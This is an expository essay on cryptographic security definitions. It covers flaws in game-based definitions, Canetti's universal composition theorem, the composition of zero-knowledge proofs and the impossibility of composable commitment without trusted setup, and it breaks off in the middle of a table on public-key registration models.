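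With six values the flaw is harmless, because anyone who sees 2 can find 4 in the table. A real one-way permutation needs far more values. If a prime several hundred digits long replaces 7, and a suitable base replaces 5, the table is too long to write out, and no published method reverses the function in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. The broken scheme then reveals a random x that the correct scheme would keep secret. The argument about identical pairs doesn't depend on the size of the table, so the broken scheme still passes.

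A simulation-based definition rules out the broken scheme. The attacker on that scheme outputs x every time, and a simulator that receives only π(x) could match this only by inverting π.

The example also works without assigning the whole function to the empty key. Boneh and colleagues give a version in which π(x) is available only to the holder of one genuine restricted key. The correct scheme encrypts π(x) with ordinary public-key encryption, the broken scheme encrypts x in the same way, and the restricted key is the ordinary decryption key. An attacker who never requests the key faces secure encryption, and one who requests it can submit only identical messages. Barbosa and Farshim point out in *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes* that the same restriction applies to any function that never gives two messages the same output.

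The rule bars a pair of messages whenever their permitted outputs differ. In effect, it treats an attacker who has π(x) as already knowing x, because π(x) determines x completely, even though nobody can compute x from it. Boneh and colleagues conclude, in what they call a subjective judgment, that the game gives no meaningful guarantee if an application depends on the output being hard to reverse. The auditor's key is different, because no amount of computing power could extract the exact salary from "above 50,000".

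Many functional encryption schemes avoid the problem. In identity-based encryption, the sender encrypts to a name or an email address, and a key either opens the message or reveals nothing new about it. Boneh and colleagues study a large class of such schemes, in which anyone can read the access label on the ciphertext. They show how to convert a scheme in this class that passes the game into one that meets their simulation-based definition. The proof models a hash function as a public random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

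No scheme can meet their simulation-based definition without an idealisation of this kind, even for identity-based encryption. Barbosa and Farshim found that the definition also accepts a scheme it should reject. They replace π with a trapdoor permutation, which anyone can reverse with a secret, the trapdoor, generated alongside it. Setup destroys the trapdoor, so a key-holder should learn only π(x), but the scheme gives the key-holder x, as before. The definition lets the simulator run setup itself, so the simulator can keep the trapdoor, reverse π(x) and reproduce whatever the real attacker outputs. Barbosa and Farshim's own definition prevents this by making the simulator work with honestly generated parameters.

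### A test that had to come last

In the key-exchange game, the attacker picks a session and tries to tell its key from a random value. Bellare and Rogaway's 1995 version required this test to be the attacker's last move. Rackoff soon showed by example that a protocol could meet this definition and still be unsafe for some applications that use the key. Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway (2000), in *Authenticated Key Exchange Secure against Dictionary Attacks*, report that Bellare and Rogaway traced the problem to the restriction on the test and solved it by removing that restriction.

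The restriction can let a flawed protocol pass, even though an attacker who has received the test value seems to have all it needs to make a guess. In an invented example, Alice and Bob agree on a random key by some secure method. Alice's program then waits for confirmation, answering "yes" to anyone who sends it the correct key and "no" to anyone else. This protocol passes under the 1995 rule because the attacker doesn't know the key before the test, so its guesses all get "no", and it can't send anything after the test. Without the rule, the attacker could forward the test value to Alice's program and learn at once whether it is the real key.

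The difference matters as soon as Alice uses the key. Suppose she encrypts an order by combining it with the key bit by bit, and the attacker knows that the order is either "buy" or "sell", padded to the same length. The attacker assumes "buy", computes the key that would encrypt "buy" to the ciphertext it sees, and sends that key to Alice's program. The program's response reveals which order she sent. Ordinary use of a key can therefore give an attacker a candidate value to check, but the 1995 game allowed the attacker no further moves to check it.

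In *Analysis of Key-Exchange Protocols and Their Use for Building Secure Channels*, Canetti and Krawczyk proved that if a protocol passes their version of the game, its keys can safely be used with standard encryption and message authentication to build a secure channel. The proof depends on the attacker's freedom to continue after the test. They also observed that Bellare and Rogaway's original definition implied the properties people often list as requirements for key exchange, such as keeping one session safe when another's key leaks. But that definition didn't guarantee secure channels, the most basic use of an exchanged key.

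Another problem with the 1995 definition was how it paired sessions. The game has to identify which two sessions belong together, because otherwise the attacker could take the tested key from the session at the other end. In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway had paired sessions by comparing the messages they sent and received. In 1995 they required only that some suitable pairing function exist. Rogaway regretted this almost immediately, because the notion was hard to explain and use, and there was no reason to think it picked out the right partner. Bellare and colleagues later switched to explicit session identifiers.

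### Integrity games, too weak and too strict

Maurer and colleagues checked a family of encryption games against a simulation-based standard called constructive cryptography. This standard describes a scheme by the ideal channel it gives a sender and receiver who start with an insecure channel and a shared key. The best case is a secure channel, where the attacker learns only the length of each message and can only deliver or drop it.

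One of the games they found too weak tests plaintext integrity (INT-PTXT). The attacker can obtain encryptions of messages it chooses, and it wins if it makes a ciphertext that decrypts to a message it never submitted. In the original version, it could also submit ciphertexts to be checked, and the challenger answered with a single bit, valid or invalid. Maurer and colleagues built a scheme that exploits this one-bit answer. Its decryption algorithm also accepts a number n together with two ciphertexts. If both ciphertexts are valid, the algorithm outputs the message from the first if the nth bit of the secret key is 0, and the message from the second if it is 1.

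In the game, the attacker can predict the answer to a query that combines two ciphertexts from whether each is valid, so it learns nothing from the query. In practice, the attacker could combine an old ciphertext for "buy" with one for "sell" and watch which order the receiver carries out. Each attempt reveals one bit of the key, so recovering a 128-bit key takes 128 attempts. The game can be repaired by having the challenger return the decrypted message instead of the validity bit.

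Even with that repair, a scheme can pass one game for privacy and another for integrity and still leak information. Maurer and colleagues revisit an example from Krawczyk. The sender attaches an authentication tag to the message, then encodes each bit as two bits. A 1 becomes 11, and a 0 becomes 00, 01 or 10 at random. The sender then encrypts the result with a one-time pad, which combines each bit with a fresh random key bit.

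Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the corresponding encoded bit. If the original bit was 1, then 11 becomes 01 or 10, which both decode to 0, so the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. If the original bit was 0 and its three encodings are equally likely, the flip produces 11 a third of the time, and otherwise the receiver accepts the message. An attacker who sees the receiver accept the altered ciphertext therefore knows the bit was 0.

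The one-time pad lets the scheme pass the IND-CPA game, where the attacker can't tamper with ciphertexts and watch for rejections. The tag lets it pass INT-PTXT, where the attacker can do both but wins only by getting a new message accepted. Maurer and colleagues class the leak as weak integrity because the attacker can make a message's arrival depend on its content, though cryptographers often describe it as a failure of confidentiality. They also note that natural candidates, such as stream ciphers and the widely used cipher block chaining mode, don't have this vulnerability.

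Other games are stricter than they need to be. Under integrity of ciphertexts, or INT-CTXT, the attacker wins by producing any valid ciphertext that it didn't receive from the challenger. If a scheme that meets this definition is changed to append one extra bit to every ciphertext, which the receiver ignores, the attacker can flip that bit and win, although the receiver still gets the message that was sent. The extra bit also breaks IND-CCA security, because the attacker can flip it in the challenge ciphertext and ask for the result to be decrypted. A designer who insists on these definitions may reject an efficient scheme that is adequate.

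Maurer and colleagues therefore relax INT-CTXT. In their version, the attacker doesn't win by submitting a ciphertext that the receiver can recognise, using the secret key, as a modified copy of an honest one. A scheme that builds a confidential channel and passes this relaxed game builds a secure channel. Conversely, any scheme that builds a secure channel passes the relaxed game, though the bound on the attacker's success worsens with the square of the number of queries the attacker makes.

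A change of wording can make a game miss a leak. In one common test for encryption, the attacker tries to tell ciphertexts from random strings. In the original definition, the length of the random string depends only on the length of the message. A later version used the length of an actual encryption of the message. A scheme could then pass the test even if it produced longer ciphertexts for a salary of 61,000 than for one of 48,000, because the random strings would vary in length in the same way.

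Maurer helped develop constructive cryptography, so the standard used in this comparison is partly his own, and "too strict" means stricter than a secure channel requires. But readers can easily check the scheme that reveals its key and the scheme with the ignored bit without accepting the framework.

### How far can games be repaired?

Most of these errors are local and can be repaired with a short change, such as letting the attacker continue after the test or returning a message instead of a bit. Rogaway, who helped write the flawed 1995 definition, concluded that complex definitions are seldom exactly right at first. He thought that people eventually find and fix the problems in important definitions, and that early mistakes don't greatly reduce a good definition's value. For basic components, he preferred a simple, pessimistic definition to a more faithful and more complicated one. By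 that standard, the strictness of IND-CCA may be acceptable because the game is short and covers many uses.

Brzuska, Cremers and colleagues (2024), in *Falsifiability, Composability, and Comparability of Game-based Security Models for Key Exchange Protocols*, still use the basic key-exchange game, in which the attacker tries to tell a real key from a random one. They let the attacker test many sessions, where the keys are either all real or all random, and they prove that a protocol that passes can safely supply keys to other protocols.

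But repairs can take a long time to reach everyone. The correction to the 1995 definition circulated as folklore among specialists until Bellare and colleagues wrote it into their 2000 paper. The older method of pairing sessions by their messages has a flaw like that of INT-CTXT, because adding an irrelevant bit to a secure protocol can make it count as insecure. According to Brzuska and colleagues, Li and Schäge used mismatches of this kind to expose flaws in several existing security proofs in 2017, 24 years after the method appeared. For password-based key exchange, Lancrenon found that definitions in the style of Bellare and colleagues differed from paper to paper, with no consensus on basics such as when a party has accepted a key or which session is its partner.

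The game for functional encryption is harder to fix. The broken scheme meets the definition because a rule forces the attacker to submit identical messages. But the same rule stops the attacker from winning by simply using its keys, so without it every useful scheme would count as insecure. Boneh and colleagues kept the game for the functions where it works and used a simulation-based definition for the rest.

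## Why do some simulation definitions survive composition?

A proof that a protocol is secure on its own doesn't cover what happens when other programs run beside it. On a real network, an attacker can take a message from one protocol and send it into another. One remedy is to include the surroundings in the definition, as the key-exchange game does by letting the attacker run many sessions at once. Canetti objects that such definitions keep growing and cover only the surroundings their designers thought of. He instead defines security for a single run in a way that carries over to any larger system containing that run.

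### The composition theorem

Suppose a protocol ρ uses an ideal functionality F as a subroutine, possibly running many copies of F at once. Let π be a real protocol that realises F, and write ρ[F→π] for the protocol that results from replacing every copy of F in ρ with a run of π. Canetti's universal composition theorem is then:

Suppose π realises F. Then for every attacker A on ρ[F→π] there is a simulator S such that every environment E outputs 1 with the same probability, up to a negligible difference, whether A attacks ρ[F→π] or S attacks ρ.

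Replacing F with π changes nothing that an efficient outsider could detect. If ρ realises some larger functionality G using F, then ρ[F→π] realises G without F. A suitable ρ can arrange sequential or concurrent runs, with the same or different participants, so the theorem covers all of these without anyone having to know in advance what else will be running.

The proof replaces the real runs with ideal ones, one at a time. Say that ρ uses t copies of F.

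1. Because π realises F, there is a simulator S_π for the dummy attacker, which only relays messages. No environment can tell π with the dummy attacker from F with S_π.
2. The simulator S for the whole system runs A together with one copy of S_π for each copy of F. It sends A's messages for a run of π to the matching S_π, and passes A's other messages straight to ρ.
3. Between the real system and the ideal one lies a row of hybrids. In hybrid H_l, the first l runs to start are ideal and the rest are real. H_0 is therefore ρ[F→π] under attack by A, and H_t is ρ under attack by S.
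4. Suppose that for some environment E, the probability of outputting 1 differs by ε between H_0 and H_t. The t differences between neighbouring hybrids add up to ε, so on average they are ε/t.
5. A new environment E_π can now test a single run of π. It picks l at random and runs E, A, the rest of ρ and the other t − 1 runs inside itself. For run l it uses the outside system that it is supposed to judge. If that system is π, E is in H_{l−1}, and if it is F with S_π, E is in H_l. E_π outputs whatever E outputs, so its advantage is ε/t.

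Since π realises F, ε/t must be negligible. The number of runs t is at most polynomial in the security parameter, so ε is negligible too.

For example, if a system contains 50 replaced runs and no environment can detect any one replacement with advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, the total advantage is at most 50 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 2⁻³⁴ (roughly one in 22 billion). The 2⁻⁴⁰ bound has to hold against an environment as large as E_π, which carries out the computation of the rest of the system, including the other 49 runs.

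Replacements can also nest, since π may call a simpler functionality that another protocol realises. Each level adds to the simulator's work instead of multiplying it, so Canetti can allow the nesting depth to grow polynomially as well.

### A channel built on a key exchange

Canetti and Krawczyk describe a standard way to build a secure channel. Two parties run a key-exchange protocol and split the resulting key in two. The sender encrypts each message with one part and uses the other to compute an authentication tag on the ciphertext. A counter stops an attacker from replaying old messages.

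Without a composition theorem, a security proof has to cover the whole construction at once, including an attacker who watches ciphertexts in one session while tampering with the key exchange in another. With the theorem, the designer writes two smaller proofs. The first shows that encryption and tagging realise a secure-channel functionality when the key comes from an ideal key-exchange functionality, so the attacker has no key-exchange messages to tamper with. The second shows that the actual key-exchange protocol realises that ideal key-exchange functionality, and it doesn't involve encryption.

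If the designer later adopts a different key exchange, they have to redo only the proof about key exchange. The finished channel can serve as an ideal channel inside an auction or voting protocol.

Canetti and Krawczyk's earlier, game-based result covered only the use of an exchanged key to secure a channel. They later proved that a protocol passes the game if and only if it realises their relaxed key-exchange functionality, which extended the guarantee to any application that needs shared keys. They also proved that combining such a protocol with any IND-CPA secure encryption scheme and any secure authentication function realises their relaxed channel functionality.

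### Why a simulator is not enough

A definition can require a simulator and still not survive composition. Zero-knowledge proofs have simulators, but *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) presents two that are safe separately and leak information when run together.

Goldreich and Krawczyk's construction uses a collection of 2ⁿ numbered sets, each containing 2ⁿ strings of 4n bits. No efficient program can tell a random member of a set from a random string. An efficient program given the number of a random set also has at most a negligible probability of finding a member of it. With n = 100, each set contains 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that such collections exist. The prover has unlimited computing power, so it can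 list every set and compute K(x), a yes-or-no fact about the public input x that no efficient program can compute.

In one protocol, here called the quiz protocol, the prover sends a random set number i and the checker replies with a random string. If the string is in set i, the prover reveals K(x). In the helper protocol, the checker sends a set number and the prover replies with a random member of that set.

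Each protocol is zero-knowledge on its own. A simulator for the quiz sends a random number and never has to reveal K(x), because the checker can't find a member of the set. A simulator for the helper replies with a random string, which looks just like a member. But a dishonest checker who runs both at once can use the helper to pass the quiz:

| Step | Quiz protocol | Helper protocol |
|---|---|---|
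| 1 | Prover sends i | |
| 2 | | Checker sends i |
| 3 | | Prover sends r, a member of set i |
| 4 | Checker sends r | |
| 5 | Prover sends K(x) | |

The checker has now learned something that no simulator could compute. The quiz and the helper can be merged into a single protocol in which the checker chooses which one to run. This protocol is zero-knowledge when run once, but it leaks when two copies run in parallel.

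The original 1985 definition of zero-knowledge does not survive composition, even when one run finishes before the next begins. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved this with a protocol that reveals a member of a set in the first run, which the verifier can then use in the second. Later definitions fixed this by letting the verifier start with arbitrary extra information, but the quiz and helper protocols also satisfy those definitions.

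These protocols are contrived, and real provers don't have unlimited power. However, Goldreich and Krawczyk also cite a protocol by Feige and Shamir that has an efficient prover and is secure under hardness assumptions, but still leaks when two copies run in parallel.

Parallel runs also make more natural protocols hard to simulate. In many zero-knowledge proofs, the checker asks one of two questions at random, and neither a cheating prover nor the simulator can prepare for both. The simulator guesses the question and runs the checker. If the guess is wrong, it rewinds the checker and tries again. It needs two attempts on average. A cheating prover gets through a single round half the time, so a designer might want to run 100 rounds at once. The simulator would then have to guess all 100 questions correctly in the same attempt, which would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

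Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that if a three-message proof gives cheating provers only a negligible chance of success, a simulator that treats the checker as a black box can exist only for problems that an efficient program could solve anyway. Every zero-knowledge protocol known at the time had a black-box simulator, so nobody could prove the parallel versions safe with the simulators then in use, though the result doesn't show that those versions leak.

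Whether a simulation definition survives composition depends on how freely the environment can interact during the run. Canetti shows that an older, stand-alone definition for multi-party protocols can be restated with an environment that supplies the inputs before the run and reads the outputs afterwards. Even with a simulator and an environment, this definition guarantees composition only if no two runs overlap. The main change in universal composability is that the environment and the attacker can also exchange messages at any point during the run.

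The proof of the theorem depends on this change, because E_π has to pass messages between run l and the rest of the system as they arise. The change also prevents the simulator from rewinding, since the simulator doesn't control the environment and the environment remembers what it has already received. If a protocol with an efficient prover leaks information when two copies overlap, an environment can play the second prover and relay messages between the copies, so the protocol can't meet the definition. The lack of rewinding also makes some tasks, such as bit commitment, impossible without a setup assumption, which is an assumption that something trusted exists before the protocol starts.

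### Games that compose

Some game-based definitions compose as well, though each kind needs its own theorem. In 2011, Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues, in *Composability of Bellare-Rogaway Key Exchange Protocols*, proved one for key exchange without using a simulator anywhere. Their theorem covers any second protocol that needs only a shared key, such as a secure channel. The attacker can interact with both protocols at the same time, with some sessions still agreeing on keys while others already use them. It wins if it breaks the second protocol. Its advantage is at most

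N × (advantage against the key exchange) + (advantage against the second protocol with random keys),

where N is the number of possible sessions. With 1,000 users and up to 100 sessions for each user with each partner, N is 10⁸, or about 2²⁷. If no attacker has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against the key exchange, that term is at most about 2⁻⁵³.

The proof resembles Canetti's. It replaces the session keys with random keys one at a time. A reduction justifies each replacement by playing the key-exchange game while also running the second protocol. Once all the keys are random, the key exchange no longer helps the attacker, who has to break the second protocol itself.

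This can hold for every second protocol because the theorem excludes key exchanges that fail their own game. Suppose the key exchange includes a message encrypted under the new key, and the second protocol reveals its key to anyone who sends it such a message. An attacker could then replay the message and learn the key. The replay would fail if the second protocol used an independent random key instead, so the attacker could tell whether a key is real or random. The key exchange would therefore fail its game.

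The theorem's one extra condition is that an observer must be able to work out from public information which sessions are partners, because the reduction has to give both partners the same replacement key. Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues describe a protocol that breaks this condition. It encrypts all its messages in a way that lets anyone disguise a ciphertext without changing its content, and it pairs sessions by the hidden content. If an attacker disguises every message in transit, the observer can't match the sessions. Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues also show that a weak form of the condition is necessary for a certain kind of black-box reduction.

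Some practical protocols fall outside the theorem because they use the new key before the exchange has finished, which lets an attacker distinguish the key from a random value. The protocol in TLS was one of these. *Less is More* (Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues, 2012) introduced a weaker definition that admits such protocols and still composes.

In *State Separation for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* (2018), Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a general method. They divide a game into packages, each a set of functions with its own private variables. Other packages can call the functions but can't read the variables. Every component has a real package and an ideal one, and the component is secure if no attacker can tell which one it is calling.

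To replace one package, the proof treats all the code between it and the attacker as part of the attacker. If A is the attacker, G the package and R the code in between, then

A ∘ (R ∘ G) = (A ∘ R) ∘ G,

where the symbol ∘ means that the program on the left calls the one on the right. Both sides are the same program with the boundary drawn in a different place. The code R serves as the reduction, and nobody has to write a separate one.

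Hybrid encryption, for example, uses public-key encryption to send a fresh key, then encrypts the actual message with that key. The proof gives the shared key its own package. At first, the public-key component stores the real key there, and the message component reads it. The proof then makes the public-key component ideal, so the key package holds a random key unrelated to the one that was sent. The proof can make the message component ideal only after this step, because that component's security definition assumes a random key.

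This borrows the idea of replacing real with ideal from universal composability, but it needs no simulator because the real and ideal packages offer the same functions. Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used the same technique to obtain the 2011 key-exchange theorem as a straightforward application. *A State-Separating Proof for Yao's Garbling Scheme* (Brzuska and Oechsner, 2021) reports that researchers have also applied state-separating proofs to the way TLS and the group-messaging protocol MLS derive their keys. The *SSProve* framework lets the Coq proof assistant check such proofs.

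The method handles only steps in which the reduction reproduces the game perfectly, and harder steps need other techniques. It also assumes a single attacker program, so it doesn't cover games that split the attacker into parts with restricted communication. Even routine steps can go wrong in a written proof. In 2023, Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues revised their one-at-a-time replacement argument after a reader pointed out that it mishandled absolute values.

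### Limits of the theorem

The universal composition theorem assumes that the runs being replaced share no state with each other or with the rest of the system. Real servers often break this assumption by signing messages in every session with the same long-term key. The proof then fails because E_π has to run the other sessions itself but doesn't have the signing key, which is inside the run it is testing.

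Canetti and Rabin's joint-state theorem covers sessions that share a component, provided there is a proof that the component can safely serve many sessions. For signatures, one solution is to add a session identifier to every message before signing it, so that a signature from one session is useless in another. Further extensions cover components that unknown protocols also use, such as a public random string.

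Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues object that the resulting proof is about a modified protocol, since the original may not sign session identifiers. They similarly object that the basic theorem requires each run to have a unique identifier known to all its participants. Many existing protocols derive their own identifiers as they run, but these can't formally replace the ones the theorem needs. They also knew of only a few components that had a version able to serve many sessions safely. These objections matter less when a designer can build a new protocol around the framework.

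The theorem also requires every part of the system to be efficient. Canetti gives a counterexample, due to Prabhakaran and Sahai, that uses hard-to-find sets like those in the quiz protocol. Its functionality first announces a random set number. The user then submits a string and the number of another set. If the string is in the announced set, the functionality outputs "success". Otherwise, it outputs a random member of the other set. A protocol that only outputs random numbers and strings realises this functionality, because an efficient environment can't find or recognise a member of any of the sets.

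But with two copies of the functionality, a user can take the set that one copy announces, ask the other copy for a member of it, and submit that member to the first copy, which always returns "success". With two runs of the protocol, the user never gets "success". An environment testing one run would itself have to act as the other copy of the functionality, and no efficient program can do that.

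Finally, the theorem preserves only what an efficient environment can detect. Suppose an ideal functionality outputs 200 random bits, and a protocol realises it with a good pseudorandom generator and a secret 100-bit seed. Most 200-bit strings can never appear, but no efficient environment can detect the difference. The protocol can therefore safely replace the functionality in any efficient system where only effects detectable by such an environment matter. An argument that relies on every string being possible, or on secrecy from an attacker with unlimited computing power, no longer holds after the replacement. A protocol also may not inherit game-based properties from its functionality, so these need to be checked.

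## Why can an ideal commitment not be realised without trusted setup?

Bit commitment lets one party fix a bit now and reveal it later. The receiver can't see the bit until then, and the committer can't change it. Ordinary protocols meet game-based definitions of both requirements under modest assumptions. But Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001) that no two-party protocol can realise the natural ideal functionality for commitment without a setup assumption.

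### Hiding and binding

In the hiding game, the challenger commits to a random bit, and the attacker, playing the receiver, tries to guess it before the opening. In the binding game, the attacker makes the commitment, then the challenger picks a random bit and asks the attacker to open the commitment to that bit. An attacker who can open the commitment only one way succeeds at most half the time, so the baseline is 1/2, as in the hiding game.

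A scheme that Moni Naor published in 1991 passes both. It uses a pseudorandom generator G that stretches an n-bit seed to 4n bits:

1. The receiver sends a random string σ of 4n bits.
2. The committer picks a random seed r. It sends G(r) to commit to 0, or G(r) ⊕ σ to commit to 1. (The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of one string wherever the other has a 1.)
3. To open the commitment, the committer sends the bit and r, and the receiver repeats the calculation.

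The scheme is hiding because both possible messages look random to an efficient receiver. To open a commitment both ways, a cheating committer needs two seeds r₀ and r₁ with G(r₀) ⊕ G(r₁) = σ. There are only 2²ⁿ pairs of seeds but 2⁴ⁿ possible strings σ, so such a pair exists for a random σ with probability at most 2⁻²ⁿ. With n = 128, that is 2⁻²⁵⁶, however much computing power the committer has. Hiding is weaker, since a receiver with unlimited time could try every seed.

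### Why the simulator fails

The functionality that Canetti and Fischlin studied directly models a sealed envelope. It records the committer's bit and sends the receiver only a notice that a commitment exists. When the committer asks to open the commitment, the functionality sends the receiver the recorded bit.

If the attacker controls the committer, the simulator has to work out the bit from the committer's messages (extraction), because the functionality must receive the bit at the moment of commitment. If the attacker controls the receiver, the simulator has to produce a convincing commitment before it receives the bit, and later open it as whichever bit the functionality reveals (equivocation).

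A secure protocol should stop a receiver from extracting and a committer from equivocating, so a simulator that has to do these things needs some advantage over a real participant. In older definitions that advantage is often rewinding, but under universal composability the simulator can't rewind the environment.

Canetti and Fischlin's proof shows that the simulator could be used to attack the protocol. Suppose a protocol realises the functionality, and consider a corrupted committer that only relays messages from the environment. The environment picks a secret random bit b and generates the messages by running the honest committer's program. In the real system, the honest receiver ends up with b when the commitment is opened. In the ideal system, the receiver gets the bit only from the functionality, so the simulator must have given b to the functionality at the time of commitment. The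 simulator can therefore extract b just by exchanging messages with the honest committer's program.

A dishonest receiver can now run the same simulator that the security proof requires. It passes the simulator the messages of a real, honest committer and reads the bit that the simulator would send to the functionality. The protocol is therefore insecure, because the receiver learns the bit before the opening, whereas in the ideal system nobody could guess it correctly more than half the time.

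The proof holds even if the simulator can be designed for one particular environment and the two parties have perfectly authenticated channels. It assumes that honest parties usually finish the protocol, which excludes a protocol that does nothing. It also assumes that only two parties take part. If extra servers help and most of them are honest, a protocol can realise the functionality.

### Joining two simulators

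A more forgiving version of the commitment functionality might be realisable. For example, it could let the attacker change the committer's identity, or alter the bit if the attacker guesses a secret held by the functionality. In 2006, Datta, Derek and colleagues, in *Games and the Impossibility of Realizable Ideal Functionality*, ruled out every functionality that usually delivers the right bit and meets the hiding and binding games perfectly, so that even an attacker with unlimited computing power has no advantage.

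The theorem relies on an older result that no two-party protocol can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding without a trusted party. If a commitment hides the bit perfectly, then any conversation that commits Alice to 0 could equally have come from an honest Alice committing to 1 with different random choices. With unlimited computing power, Alice can find those choices and open the commitment as 1, so it is not perfectly binding.

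Now suppose that a protocol π realises one of these functionalities, F. Datta and colleagues use π to build exactly the kind of protocol that can't exist:

1. Alice commits honestly using π. The attacker controls the receiver, but only relays messages to the environment, which runs Bob's honest program. Because π realises F, some simulator S₁ makes everything look the same when Alice uses F instead. Alice gives her bit to F, and S₁ turns F's notifications into messages that Bob's program accepts. Together, F and S₁ can therefore do the committer's job in π.
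2. The environment now uses that pair as its committer, while an honest Bob runs π. The attacker controls the official committer and again only relays messages. Some simulator S₂ makes everything look the same when Bob uses F. It turns the pair's messages into instructions for a second copy of F, which delivers the bit to Bob. Together, S₂ and the second copy of F can do the receiver's job.
3. Joining the two halves gives the chain

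Alice → F → S₁ ⇄ S₂ → F → Bob.

Alice runs everything to the left of the double arrow on her own computer, and Bob runs everything to the right on his. Each copy of F now runs on one person's computer, so neither copy is a trusted party between them.

Bob still receives the right bit, because the environment can't detect either replacement. A dishonest Bob can replace his half with any program, but the bit is inside Alice's copy of F, which reveals nothing about it until she opens the commitment. A dishonest Alice can replace her half, but she still interacts with Bob's copy of F, which is perfectly binding. This gives a perfectly hiding and perfectly binding protocol with no trusted party, which is impossible, so π can't exist.

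This works even if π is secure only against efficient attackers, because the messages of π only connect the two simulators in the combined protocol, and the security comes from the two copies of F.

For the same reason, trusted setup is needed to realise any functionality that could be used to build a perfect commitment. One example is encryption with a shared key, if the functionality keeps messages perfectly secret, makes forged ciphertexts impossible and allows users to reveal a key after using it. Alice commits to a bit by encrypting it under a fresh key, and opens the commitment by sending the key.

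Another example is a strong form of group signature, in which a member signs anonymously for a group and a manager's key reveals who signed. To commit to a bit, Alice generates all the keys for a group of two and signs a random message as member 0 or member 1. She publishes the signature and the signing keys, and later opens the commitment by publishing the manager's key. The signatures must stay anonymous even when everyone has the signing keys, and traceable even if the manager is dishonest. Practical schemes can provide both properties against efficient attackers, so the obstacle is again the perfect functionality.

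Hash functions cause a similar problem, since a hash fixes a message that the sender may reveal later. In *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao Models with Hashes*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that no real hash function can, in general, realise the usual version of a hash in the symbolic models that automated tools use to check protocols. One reason is that a simulator may have to output a hash before it knows the message, and that hash will almost certainly not match the message. In the random oracle model, the simulator can choose the answers to hash queries afterwards, so realisation can be proved.

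### Does the functionality have to be perfect?

Datta and colleagues require an ideal functionality to withstand attackers with unlimited computing power because it is meant to be evidently secure by construction. If its security depended on a hardness assumption, anyone using it in a larger proof would have to deal with that assumption again.

Without a requirement like this, a designer could write a "functionality" that just runs Naor's scheme internally and lets the attacker send the messages of any party it controls. Naor's scheme would trivially realise this functionality, but we would learn nothing about how close the scheme is to a sealed envelope.

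Still, the requirement is a convention, and a somewhat strict one. Datta and colleagues report that it fits every example they found in the literature, but it doesn't fit Canetti and Krawczyk's relaxed key-exchange functionality, which is useful even though an attacker with unlimited time could compute the key. So the theorem leaves open whether a slightly less than perfect commitment functionality could be both realisable and useful.

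### Splittability

A later criterion closes much of this gap. Prabhakaran and Rosulek (2008), in *Cryptographic Complexity of Multi-party Computation Problems*, call a two-party functionality F splittable if somebody could sit undetected between two copies of it. Alice uses one copy and Bob uses the other. A program T plays Bob's role towards Alice's copy and Alice's role towards Bob's copy:

Alice → F → T → F → Bob.

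F is splittable if some T makes this arrangement indistinguishable from a single copy of F shared by Alice and Bob. The basic version of the criterion applies only if F does not communicate with the attacker when both parties are honest and its behaviour does not depend on which of them the attacker controls. Prabhakaran and Rosulek prove that, against attackers who choose their victims in advance, two parties with a private channel can realise such an F if and only if it is splittable.

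The proof that realisable functionalities are splittable joins two simulators, much as Datta and colleagues do, and uses the joined pair as T. The converse is easier to prove. If a suitable T exists, Alice runs her copy of F together with T, Bob runs his copy of F, and the messages between T and Bob's copy form the protocol.

The criterion makes many impossibility proofs very short, because it involves no real protocol at all:

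- **Sending a message** is splittable. T receives Alice's message from one copy and enters it into the other.
- **Commitment** is not. T learns that Alice has committed, but not to what, and must commit to some bit in Bob's copy. If Alice's bit is random, Bob receives the wrong one half the time.
- **Tossing a shared coin** is not. The two copies toss separately, so Alice and Bob see different results half the time.
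- **Sending π(x)**, where Alice enters x and π is a one-way permutation, is not splittable by an efficient program. T sees π(x) but has to enter x itself into Bob's copy. With unlimited computing power T could do this.

The argument for commitment doesn't need a perfect functionality. Suppose F takes a bit from the committer, gives the receiver something that hides the bit only from efficient programs, and delivers the same bit at the opening. T is an efficient program and has to enter the correct bit into Bob's copy, so if it succeeded, it would have found a bit that F hides from efficient programs. The assumption about unlimited attackers therefore matters only for less natural functionalities, such as the one that runs Naor's scheme and never takes a bit from a dishonest committer.

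### Giving the simulator an advantage

The impossibility proofs all turn the simulator into an attacker. Any remedy that keeps the ideal functionality must therefore give the simulator something that a real participant lacks.

A common reference string is the best-known setup assumption. Everyone can read the string, but nobody knows any secrets about how it was made. In the ideal system the simulator creates the string, so it can build in secrets of its own. In one of Canetti and Fischlin's protocols, the string contains σ and the public descriptions of two generators, G₀ and G₁. The committer sends G₀(r) to commit to 0 or G₁(r) ⊕ σ to commit to 1. Each generator has a trapdoor, and anyone who holds it can recognise that generator's outputs.

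The simulator picks two seeds and sets σ = G₀(r₀) ⊕ G₁(r₁), which looks random to everyone else. It can then send G₀(r₀) as a commitment and open it as 0 with r₀ or as 1 with r₁. To extract a bit from a dishonest committer, it uses the trapdoor to check whether the message is an output of G₀. A dishonest receiver can't do the same, because it doesn't choose the reference string.

This protocol needs a fresh piece of the string for every committed bit, though Canetti and Fischlin also give one that reuses a short string. Trusting a string makes much more than commitment possible, because, as Canetti explains in *Treading the Impossible*, a realisable commitment functionality is enough to realise practically any other functionality.

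But whoever generates the string can do what the simulator does. Kidron and Lindell (2010), in *Impossibility Results for Universal Composability in Public-Key Models and with Fixed Inputs*, warn that this party may be able to learn everyone's inputs in every run just by eavesdropping. An ordinary certificate authority, which vouches for people's public keys, has much less power. To cheat, it has to post false keys and actively interfere with each run. They therefore asked whether public keys could replace the string, and found that it depends on how people register them:

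| How parties register keys | Does the impossibility remain? |
|---|---|
| Anyone can post any key on a public board at any time | Yes |
| Everyone posts a key before the secure protocol starts, while other protocols may be running | Yes |
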